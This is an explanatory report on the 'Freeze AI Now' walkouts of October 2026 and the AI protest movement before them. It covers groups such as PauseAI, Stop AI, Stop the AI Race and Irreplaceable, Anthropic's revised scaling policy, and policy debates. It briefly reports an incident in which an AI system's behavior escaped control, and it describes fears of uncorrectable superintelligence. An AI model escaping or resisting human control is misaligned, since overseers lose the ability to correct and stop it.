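# The "Freeze AI Now" protests of October 20, 2026

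## What happened on October 20, 2026, and the background to it

On Tuesday, October 20, 2026, students, workers and activists across the United States rallied or walked out of class to demand a freeze on the development of artificial intelligence. They wanted the freeze to last until the country had stronger safety rules, a public say over how AI is used and a way of sharing its economic benefits. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched that August, called the protests along with 22 partner groups. People gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, on the steps of the State House in Boston and on college campuses. Organizers counted more than 45 walkouts in 31 states, according to Athol Daily News' *Ralliers demand frontier AI freeze at Beacon Hill rally* (2026), while KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) gives a figure of 50 cities and campuses. Reporters described small crowds, with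 about two dozen people in San Francisco and dozens in Boston. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) describes dozens more at SUNY Purchase, a state college north of New York City.

### Frontier AI in October 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write a program, draft a letter and work through a proof, unlike software that does one job, such as reading X-rays. A company trains a model by running an enormous amount of calculation, called compute, over text, code and images until the model can produce such material itself. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. Compute on this scale costs so much that only a handful of companies stay at the frontier. In the United States they are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes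 Claude, and Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. *AI is not just coming for your job*, a page by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, describes the same five as racing to automate human work. Chinese companies also build strong models, which a freeze limited to the United States would not cover.

By October 2026 these models were doing work that skilled people had done until recently. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). On October 6, two weeks before the protests, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*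 (October 2026). The companies had less success controlling their models. In July the OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, referred to a recent case in which an AI system's behavior had escaped control.

The protests concerned both the development of AI models and their use, which are separate activities. Once a company has trained a model, it can offer it to millions of people for as long as it likes. A halt to development would prevent the next model, but today's ChatGPT would keep running, and any effects it already has on jobs and homework would continue.

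### Freeze, pause, conditional pause and moratorium

People who want to stop AI use several words for it, often loosely. KQED's report uses both "freeze" and "pause" for what the San Francisco crowd demanded. The words differ in who has to stop and in what would let the work start again.

The October 20 protesters used "freeze" to mean a halt to AI development until the country meets conditions on safety, public say and shared benefits. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), a notice for an October 13 workshop at MIT, invited people to help organize a walkout and demand a stop "until a plan is established for safety, public oversight, and shared benefits." The last condition is unusual because it would keep the freeze in place even if a company proved its next model perfectly safe, as long as nobody had settled who gets the gains.

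The organizers took the word "freeze" from the campaign against nuclear weapons. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page advertising the day, recalls the rally of June 12, 1982, when by its count a million people gathered in Central Park in New York. The comparison is loose, because the nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together, whereas the Boston organizers, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026), wanted a national freeze.

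A pause is a temporary stop to developing more capable AI, whether companies choose it or a law requires it. It need not depend on how anyone shares AI's benefits. In early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Irreplaceable's walkout page linked to Sanders's announcement.

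In July, the group Stop the AI Race, later a partner in the October protests, marched through San Francisco to ask the head of each major AI company for a conditional pause, a promise to stop if every other leading company also stops. The demand addresses the excuse that a company that stops alone merely hands the lead to a rival. A company gives up nothing by promising, since it would not have to stop until all the others had credibly agreed to. The writer Robin Sloan joined the march for this reason. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), he calls the demand elegant and says he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. The plan's weak point is that the companies would need some way to check on one another for their agreement to be credible.

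A moratorium is a temporary ban by a government or another authority, and it can cover something much narrower than AI development. Data center moratoriums are the common example. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that they were among the measures an AI industry campaign fund was fighting in the 2026 elections. A county that adopts one blocks new data centers, but companies can keep training models in the ones they already have.

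### Four worries

Irreplaceable says it wants "a say, a stake and a slowdown", meaning public control over AI's uses, a share in its gains, and a stop to systems that threaten humanity. The slogan combines worries that had separate histories and followings. Boston 25 News reported that speakers at the State House would talk about jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety. In *‘It’s a black box’*, Adame (2026) described the Boston walkout as a warning about risks to the community, lives and jobs. Four of these worries need explanation.

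Students close to graduation talked about jobs. Ryan Dolinsky, a SUNY Purchase senior who studies math, computer science and social sciences, told News 12 Westchester of a fear that AI would replace coding and other entry-level work. PauseAI argues that job loss is the AI companies' stated goal, and quotes OpenAI on building systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work." That stretches the source a little, because OpenAI's charter uses the phrase to define artificial general intelligence and says the company's mission is to make sure such systems benefit everyone. Still, systems that met this definition would be able to do most jobs. Labor unions also raised this worry. Union leaders were among Irreplaceable's founders, and National Nurses United was a partner in the walkout.

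Data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI models, use a lot of electricity, and many use water for cooling. This is the most local of the four concerns because data centers affect the people who live near them. Protesters in San Francisco carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers," and Irreplaceable blames AI for rising electricity bills across the country. Most of the coalition members focused on this concern were climate and environmental groups, including the Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders and Food & Water Watch.

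Teachers and students worried about AI's effect on learning. "People can't write basic essays," Zoe Marks, a senior at SUNY Purchase, told News 12 Westchester. In Boston, Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, the state's largest teachers' union, said that schools "are not feeding troughs for AI investors," Athol Daily News reported. Parents' groups were also worried about children's safety. New York City's schools had already acted in early September, banning students through eighth grade from using generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like).

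Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. People worried about it fear that companies will build superintelligence before they know how to make it reliably do what people want, and that nobody will then be able to correct it or switch it off. AI safety groups such as Stop the AI Race brought this worry to the coalition, but some of the best-known people who voice it work at the AI companies themselves. In July, according to the OECD entry, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies petitioned the US government to support ways to deliberately control the pace of advanced AI.

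The fear had also reached students who build AI. *Questioning Dangerous Technologies at MIT* (Marx, 2026) describes a September meeting of Radius, an ethics program at MIT, where a doctoral student asked who was scared about AI safety. All of the roughly fifty students in the room raised their hands. The program's director recalled a symposium three years earlier where hardly any of the hundred students and researchers had admitted to any concern. People who come to an ethics program's opening meeting don't represent MIT as a whole, so the show of hands is better evidence of who was ready to organize than of what the campus thought.

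These constituencies were already coming together before Irreplaceable existed. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement from March, is endorsed by the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Parents RISE!, as well as the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, which campaign on existential risk. Endorsing the declaration did not commit anyone to the October protests, and most of these organizations are not on Irreplaceable's list of partners. The public mood was also souring. In *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) saw the protesters outside a G20 gathering of technology executives in early September as a sign of the industry's growing unpopularity.

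Some groups also took up concerns outside their own field. On December 1, six weeks after the protests, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, called for an immediate pause on frontier systems that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026), she asks for independently verified safeguards before such work resumes and a ban on AI that improves itself without human help. A few years earlier, one would have expected the head of a teachers' union to talk about cheating and leave such demands to safety researchers.

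The four worries do not all have the same remedy, though. A halt to new models would directly address existential risk, which comes mainly from systems that do not exist yet. It would do much less for a student whose classmates already hand in essays written by ChatGPT, or for a town whose data center is already running. For those people, a public say over how AI is used is probably the more important part of the demand, and a halt might be useful mostly as leverage to get it.

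### Federal law and the coming election

The protesters wanted Congress to act. It had passed no general law on frontier AI, and the Sanders–Casar bill had not become law. Existing federal law dealt with particular uses of AI. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, for instance, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. No federal statute required a company to get permission before training a more capable model, or set a point at which it had to stop. An order that President Biden signed in 2023 had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

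Some states had gone further. A California law from September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Much of the argument in Washington was therefore about whether the federal government should preempt, or override, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ban on enforcing state AI laws, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

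In that dispute, "freeze" means nearly the opposite of what it meant on the protesters' signs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* warns of legislation that would freeze state and local AI rules, which would restrain regulators rather than companies. The petition, which had gathered over 25,000 signatures, was addressed to a commission of House Democrats that was expected to help write the party's platform on AI. Public Citizen, one of the groups behind the petition, was also a partner in the October 20 walkout.

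The midterm elections, on November 3, were two weeks away. Voters would choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, and the AI industry had already spent a lot of money to influence the result. Yildirim reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates), had spent tens of millions of dollars and was campaigning against candidates who favored stricter AI rules or limits on data centers. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and, at first, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife had promised $50 million. At the end of September, almost three weeks before the walkouts, the *New York Times* reported that Brockman was withdrawing his support after a backlash.

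## Protests against AI companies from 2023 to September 2026

People had protested against AI companies for more than three years before October 20, mostly outside a few office buildings in San Francisco and London. The first groups drew a dozen people at a time. Crowds did not reach the hundreds until 2026, and some protests that year were still smaller.

### PauseAI and the split over breaking the law

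Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. He took the name from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published that March, asking companies to pause work on their most powerful models. The institute is now the group's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). PauseAI held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and then spread through local chapters. PauseAI US is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who used to work on animal welfare.

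On a Monday morning in May 2024, about a dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a pause before the next generation of models, and governments and AI companies were to meet in Seoul the following week to discuss safety commitments. Some of the protesters' signs, meant for employees arriving at work, read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." OpenAI announced a better version of ChatGPT the same day. KQED reported that the company did not answer a request for comment.

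PauseAI forbids its volunteers from breaking the law, but two of them, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which wanted the government to shut down OpenAI immediately.

Stop AI consisted mostly of a few people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Between October 2024 and February 2025 they repeatedly blocked OpenAI's doors. On Saturday, February 22, 2025, Reichstadter locked the front doors shut with a steel chain, and he and others sat in front of them until police detained several of the group. The offices were closed that day, so the blockade can't have disrupted much work at OpenAI. The activists mainly wanted attention, but also a trial.

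Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for over 40 years, with trespassing and other misdemeanors. All three admitted blocking the company's business but planned to argue that the danger justified it. Kaufmyn spoke of a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years." In November 2025 a member of their defense team went onto a theater stage and served Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a subpoena to testify. His lawyers tried to have it thrown out. The court postponed the trial to January 29, 2026, according to KQED. In early December 2025 police arrested Reichstadter again for allegedly returning to OpenAI's premises against a judge's order.

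On November 21 OpenAI locked down its offices after threats that the authorities believed came from Kirchner. Stop AI announced the next day that he had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. During an argument within the group, he had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence. Blocking a door is much less serious than threatening people, and Stop AI itself published the warning, but the episode made Elmore's strictness in 2024 easier to defend.

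### Google DeepMind and the hunger strikes of 2025

In London the protesters concentrated on Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. About 60 people joined a PauseAI protest there in June 2025. They accused the company of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without honoring its earlier commitments on risk assessment. This complaint was narrower than the one in San Francisco the year before and harder to dismiss, because the protesters were asking Google to do what it had already promised.

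In September 2025, Reichstadter held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi, later an organizer of Stop the AI Race, held one outside Google DeepMind's London office. The London protesters wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to agree to a conditional pause. According to Stop the AI Race's sign-up page for its first march, Hassabis said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones involved, according to the group's page for its second march.

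Neither man had promised anything, and other companies were involved. There is also no good evidence that the hunger strikes changed Hassabis's mind; they may only have given him an occasion to say what he already thought. But the remarks helped the organizers, who could now ask the other chief executives to match a rival's public statement.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause alone

A month after Davos, Anthropic withdrew the closest thing it had to a pause commitment. Since September 2023 the company had followed a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then rules. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place against misuse and theft. The original text "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic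 ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, also describes the old rule as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The rule applied whether or not any other company stopped.

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, has no such rule. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while others continue, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to the industry measures alone. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead," and Semafor's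 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated the remark.

The announcement by Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons, including one that is a difficulty for any rule of this type. The old policy assumed that tests would show when a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, but in biology they didn't. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this wasn't enough to show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that stronger models arrived before the results. The company also complained that the federal government had done little about safety, and that no single company could build some of the defenses its later safety levels would need.

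Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. The second promise somewhat resembles the conditional pause that protesters wanted, but it commits Anthropic to match its rivals' precautions and would not require it to stop if they did. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and warns that it will often have too little evidence to tell whether either promise applies.

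*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a supporter of the change inside Anthropic, notes that the company could always revise its policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he preferred the company to back away from its commitments openly rather than quietly later, but concluded that it had basically given up on hard commitments. Because Anthropic could rewrite its promise, the promise was always weaker than it sounded, but outsiders could hold the company to it while it stood. Stop the AI Race gave its removal as one of the reasons for marching on Anthropic's offices in March.

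### London, the Pentagon contract and the march of March 21

Four days after the policy change, on Saturday, February 28, hundreds of people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in the King's Cross district of London. Organizers said the crowd reached 500. Future Humanism's *500 People Marched Against AI in London* (2026) calls it the largest anti-AI protest on record. That is plausible for protests against AI companies, but the claim relies on the organizers' upper figure. The marchers' demands ranged from citizens' assemblies on AI policy to a full pause.

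The next protest in San Francisco was about the military use of AI. Anthropic had been negotiating with the Pentagon over contract language that would bar the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The talks failed, OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the military's main AI supplier, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries. On Tuesday, March 3, about three dozen people gathered at OpenAI's headquarters at short notice, many of them from QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT. They chalked slogans on the pavement and chanted at employees to quit.

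Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported protesters' reasons for coming. Surveillance and robot weapons were the common theme, but one woman worried mostly about the water and electricity that data centers use, a retired teacher disliked billionaires, and several people were handing out a petition to tax them. David Krueger, a computer science professor, told the crowd that AI would kill everybody. Most of those interviewed used AI regularly, and some were devoted to Claude, although Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause a week earlier. Krueger said he wanted to form a "broad anti-AI coalition," but the reporter left unsure whether any coalition existed. The complaints were similar to those that Irreplaceable would bring together in August, but no organization existed to do this in March.

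Stop the AI Race, by contrast, asked for only one thing, the conditional pause. On Saturday, March 21, it marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), the local television station's report, puts the crowd outside Anthropic at "dozens." Futurism reported nearly 200, but it was summarizing other outlets' coverage and did not describe a count of its own. That figure may well have originated with the organizers' sign-up page, which lists 189 people as having gone. People who register for a free event often stay home, while others turn up without registering or join a march halfway. "Dozens" comes from the more direct report, though it describes only the start of the march.

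People from PauseAI, QuitGPT and Stop AI were in the crowd. Elmore had expelled Stop AI's founders two years earlier, but all three groups could join a legal march with one modest demand.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, a man attacked Altman's house in San Francisco and then made threats at OpenAI's headquarters. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the violence and said the 20-year-old suspect had never been a member, but he had used both groups' public online forums.

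PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its public Discord chat server over two years, none of which explicitly called for violence. One, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore said that the server had nothing to do with PauseAI US's organizing, and that her group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message to avoid any link with extremists. Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its forum, asked whether talk of violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

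These are the groups' own accounts, but nothing in Goldman's reporting contradicts them or connects either organization with the attack. The dispute was over whether talk of imminent extinction drives people to violence even when the speaker rejects violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of these groups, argued that it does. She said young and anxious followers who hear that everyone is about to die may take extreme action, and that the lockdown at OpenAI in November had been a warning. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it too easy to lump people who want regulation or a pause together with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought ignoring the complaints would do more to feed extremism, and gave the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who turned violent after nobody listened to them.

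One case isn't enough to decide between these views, but it shows a weakness in Elmore's answer, because vetting applies only to volunteers and this man wasn't one. Anyone can read a public forum, agree with the diagnosis and ignore the rules. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, concluded that the group should keep protesting "to give people something other than violence to do."

### The marches of July and September

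Stop the AI Race planned its second march for June 27 but held it on Saturday, July 11. Some people in AI safety feared that their professional standing would suffer if colleagues saw them at a protest. *You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal to them on an online forum, argued that if everyone stayed home for that reason, nobody would publicly express a view that many of them held.

Hundreds of people joined the march, according to *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), by a local reporter who photographed it. They walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Protesters held a giant orange PauseAI banner beneath OpenAI's skybridge, and another banner read "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE." Other published figures for the day range from more than 100 to about 400, which may not conflict, since a crowd of 400 is also more than 100. If the local station's count for March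 is right, any of these figures would make this the largest of the San Francisco protests described here.

The group tried again on September 17, the last day of Dreamforce, the annual San Francisco conference of the software company Salesforce. Recent news favored its cause. Barmann (2026), announcing the march in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, noted that Amodei had just endorsed slowing down the AI race and that OpenAI had postponed its sale of shares to the public. About two dozen people came, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

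| Date | Organizer or campaign | Target | Tactic | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | PauseAI | OpenAI, San Francisco | Rally | KQED: about a dozen |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | Stop AI | OpenAI, San Francisco | Blocking the doors | KQED: police detained several people on February 22 |
| June 2025 | PauseAI | Google DeepMind, London | Rally | About 60 |
| September 2025 | Individual activists | Anthropic, San Francisco; Google DeepMind, London | Hunger strikes | A few people |
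| February 28, 2026 | March Against the Machines | OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, London | March | Platformer: hundreds; organizers: up to 500 |
| March 3, 2026 | QuitGPT | OpenAI, San Francisco | Rally | Platformer: about three dozen |
| March 21, 2026 | Stop the AI Race | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | March | Campbell: dozens; Futurism: nearly 200 |
| July 11, 2026 | Stop the AI Race | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | March | Hunter: hundreds; other figures: more than 100, about 400 |
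| September 17, 2026 | Stop the AI Race | Dreamforce conference, San Francisco | Rally | Torrez: about two dozen |

The day of the week probably explains much of the drop in turnout from July to September. The three marches of 2026 took place on Saturdays, while the Dreamforce rally was on a Thursday morning, when most potential supporters were at work or in class. The Pentagon protest, also on a weekday, was small too. The September turnout is therefore weak evidence that interest had faded. The October 20 protests would also fall on a weekday, a Tuesday.

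### Data centers

Over the same years, a separate and larger set of protests targeted data centers. By March 2025, the research project Data Center Watch had counted 142 local groups in 24 states opposing them. In February 2026, according to Platformer, 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital to protest data center construction in the state, which has more data centers than any other. The march drew several times as many people as the protest over OpenAI's military contract a few weeks later, though data centers were a much less prominent issue nationally.

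Residents who object to a data center can ask the county zoning board to reject it, while the protesters outside Anthropic could only appeal to the company itself. Residents can also object to a power line or a higher electricity bill without having a view on superintelligence or disliking AI.

Their complaints about the cost of electricity are stronger than their complaints about water. Data centers can strain supplies where water is already short, but experts have pointed out that popular figures for AI's water use are too high, sometimes by orders of magnitude. In early March 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies signed a pledge at the White House to pay for the new power generation their data centers need. The pledge depends on states and local utilities for enforcement and has no penalties for companies that refuse.

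Until the summer of 2026, few organizations belonged to both camps. The Sunrise Movement came closest. Its members protested outside Altman's house in July 2025, mainly over his support for President Trump's budget bill, but also over the energy use of data centers and the loss of jobs to AI.

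## August 2026: Irreplaceable and its coalition

Irreplaceable launched five months after David Krueger called for a broad anti-AI coalition, and it had much the same idea. KQED describes its founders as several climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. KQED does not name them, and their names do not appear on the group's home page, in its published plan or on its careers page. KQED does identify one organizer, Jeremy Ornstein, who led the San Francisco rally.

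Irreplaceable tells job applicants it wants federal policy that "prevents the development of superintelligence." Its home page, which is written for a wider audience, does not use the word "superintelligence" and starts with jobs, children's safety and electricity bills.

### Legal form and money

KQED calls Irreplaceable a nonprofit, but the group's home page does not specify which kind. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the U.S. tax code can offer donors a tax deduction, but it may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates. A 501(c)(4) group can lobby freely and do some election work, but its donors get no deduction. Irreplaceable's plans suggest a 501(c)(4) or a linked pair of organizations, because it wants to give or withhold support based on what politicians promise. One of its partners, Humans in Control, has both kinds of organization for this reason, and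 uses its 501(c)(4) to pay for work with candidates that a charity could not legally fund.

Irreplaceable's funding is just as hard to trace. The group calls itself a "people-powered movement" and collects donations through ActBlue, a fundraising platform for Democratic candidates and progressive groups. It names no large donors on its home page. A group that started in August 2026 would normally file its first annual tax return in 2027, and even then it could leave donors' names out of the public copy. Small donations or a few foundations may have paid for the launch.

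Humans in Control is more open about taking money from the AI industry. It accepts money from employees of frontier AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. Its founder, Vael Gates, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that grassroots groups have received far less money than other parts of AI safety, and that new money would be useful within weeks. Gates has an obvious interest in the matter, and the argument is about AI safety groups in general. Irreplaceable wasn't hiring in August, which could mean that its budget was tight or just that it was fully staffed.

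### One task for each year to 2030

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* gives the group a task for each year. In 2026, the group is to build a base by recruiting millions of people who are already angry about data centers, electric bills, layoffs and AI's effect on their children. In 2027, it would form a coalition of unions, climate groups, consumer and children's advocates, parents, clergy, nurses, teachers and other workers. The coalition would agree on a federal agenda.

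Irreplaceable wants every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown" in 2028, the year of the next presidential election, in return for the movement's support. In 2029 it would push the new president and Congress to pass legislation in their first hundred days. Members of Congress who took the industry's side would face "hundreds of angry people at every town hall." Irreplaceable wants binding regulations in place by January 1, 2030, including a legal barrier against any AI that puts humans and the planet at risk.

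The schedule for the last step is very tight. A president who takes office on January 20, 2029 reaches the hundredth day at the end of April, which leaves eight months in the year. Federal agencies often need longer than that to write a major rule, and companies can then challenge it in court. Congress could avoid some of the delay by putting the limits in the law itself, but it would then have to settle the hard technical questions, such as how much compute to allow, within the hundred days.

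They would also need votes from both parties. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and neither party has held that many seats since early 2010. Support from both parties helped pass the Civil Rights Act in 1964, when 27 Republican senators voted to end the filibuster against it. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, uses the same law to argue that movements matter more than who is in office. However, the post credits the law to a conservative president, and Lyndon Johnson wasn't a conservative.

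Irreplaceable did not follow the order of its own plan. It had 22 partners by mid-October 2026, although the plan scheduled the coalition for 2027, and it had no detailed federal agenda. The plan also does not include a freeze or a walkout. The group seems to have adopted the freeze in September, judging by the date in its petition's web address.

With a deadline of 2030, rules could come after the superintelligent systems they are meant to prevent. Gates believes the window for slowing AI down is probably short. Krueger later founded Evitable, another partner in the walkout. In *AI is not inevitable*, the post announcing the organization, he writes that nobody knows how fast AI will progress, and that it would be unreasonable to bet everyone's life on its stalling.

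Yet Humans in Control, which shares this fear, plans to follow almost the same timeline. It is recruiting volunteers in states that vote early in the presidential primaries, where candidates are still forming their positions and have to answer questions in person. It hopes that whoever wins in 2028 will take executive action in early 2029. An executive order needs no Senate votes, though the next president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's. Irreplaceable's plan ends with federal law, but Humans in Control ultimately wants an international agreement that no country or company may build superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

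Both groups chose 2028 mainly because volunteer organizations take years to build and presidential elections are held every four years. The choice does not imply that either group thought the danger was at least that far away. Irreplaceable may have demanded a freeze so that it had something immediate to ask for while it prepared for 2029, though this is a guess.

### The 22 partners

The walkout page listed 18 partners on October 14. By October 16 Irreplaceable had added Generation Common Good, New York Communities for Change, Campus Climate Network and the Center for Organizing.

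| Kind | Partners on October 16 |
|---|---|
| Youth | Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow, Blue Future, Generation Common Good |
| Climate and environment | Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, Food & Water Watch, Campus Climate Network |
| Community organizing | Popular Democracy in Action, New York Communities for Change, Center for Organizing, Everyday People |
| Immigrant and racial justice | Make the Road States, 18 Million Rising, Schools Drop ICE |
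| AI safety | Evitable, Stop the AI Race, Humans in Control |
| Women's | Women's March, UltraViolet |
| Labor | National Nurses United |
| Consumer | Public Citizen |

The sorting is rough. Sunrise and Campus Climate Network are youth groups as well as climate groups, and Everyday People and Generation Common Good are sorted only by their names. The total of 22 partners is also slightly inflated, because it counts both the Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE, a campaign about immigration enforcement that Sunrise lists as its own.

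The page lists the partners without their roles, which could be anything from running a rally to lending a logo. Stop the AI Race, which had organized the marches on the companies' offices, supplied a speaker, Max Blair, for the rally at OpenAI. It is easier to describe what the other partners had to offer than what they did on October 20.

Evitable works mostly on persuasion. It produces material explaining AI's risks, tries different ways of delivering its message and seeks prominent media appearances. It argues that "AI is not inevitable, it is a political choice." Public Citizen, which Ralph Nader founded in 1971, knows how to lobby Congress and had worked on a similar alliance before, the People's AI Action Plan, which it describes as an effort by groups working on labor, climate, children's online safety and immigration. That plan also began with broad aims and left its members to work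 out the concrete policies.

Members of National Nurses United, the country's largest union of registered nurses, had protested since 2024 against hospitals using AI in decisions about patient care and staffing. Sunrise's experience in organizing students probably mattered more on the day of the protests than contacts in Washington, because 19 of the 22 sites listed on the page on October 16 were colleges.

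The list leaves out some local organizers, such as the Massachusetts AI Action Network, which was involved in the Boston protest. Partners also planned their own events. Humans in Control had planned a separate day of action for November 14, when volunteers across the country were to give presentations on AI's risks.

That group got a new executive director on August 10, the month of Irreplaceable's launch, when Jon Warnow took over from Gates. He had co-founded the climate group 350.org and helped organize the People's Climate March, and according to Humans in Control he joined after becoming worried about advanced AI. His appointment brought in some of the mass-campaign experience that climate organizers had gained over two decades and that people who understood the technical risks often lacked.

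### Jobs, climate and extinction

Irreplaceable promised in its appeal for the walkout that people would not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. Nearly every partner can find its own cause in that list, but it is harder for them to agree on what to accept in exchange.

Congress could offer generous support for laid-off workers and strict limits on data centers' use of power and water, but let companies keep training more capable models. A union or a climate group might reasonably accept that deal, but Evitable would lose the one thing it was founded to win. Conversely, a treaty against superintelligence could satisfy Humans in Control while hospitals kept using today's AI in place of nurses' judgment. The partners can put off choosing between these goals until Congress makes them an offer.

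Labor and climate groups already disagree about data centers. In June, leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, met in Minneapolis and called for significant regulation of AI. But Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) also reported that unions saw opportunities for their members in building data centers. Food & Water Watch had called for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025. The only union on Irreplaceable's list represents nurses, so the coalition avoids this disagreement for now. But it also lacks the electricians and construction workers whose support would most impress a skeptical member of Congress.

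Unions don't necessarily want a halt, either. According to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026), leaders of several of the largest unions appeared with Senator Sanders in April, attacked "AI oligarchs" and called for an equitable rollout with workers in charge. A rollout means that the technology keeps coming, so this position fits Irreplaceable's aims of a say and a stake quite well, but fits its aim of a slowdown less well.

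People who work on existing harms have often had another reason to keep their distance from AI safety groups. They suspected that executives talked about extinction to make their products sound powerful and to distract from the harm those products were already doing. By September some were willing to take the warning seriously without trusting the executives who gave it. The digital rights group Fight for the Future, which was not on the partner list, put this position in the title of its *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). A coalition of this kind probably needs many of its members to think that way.

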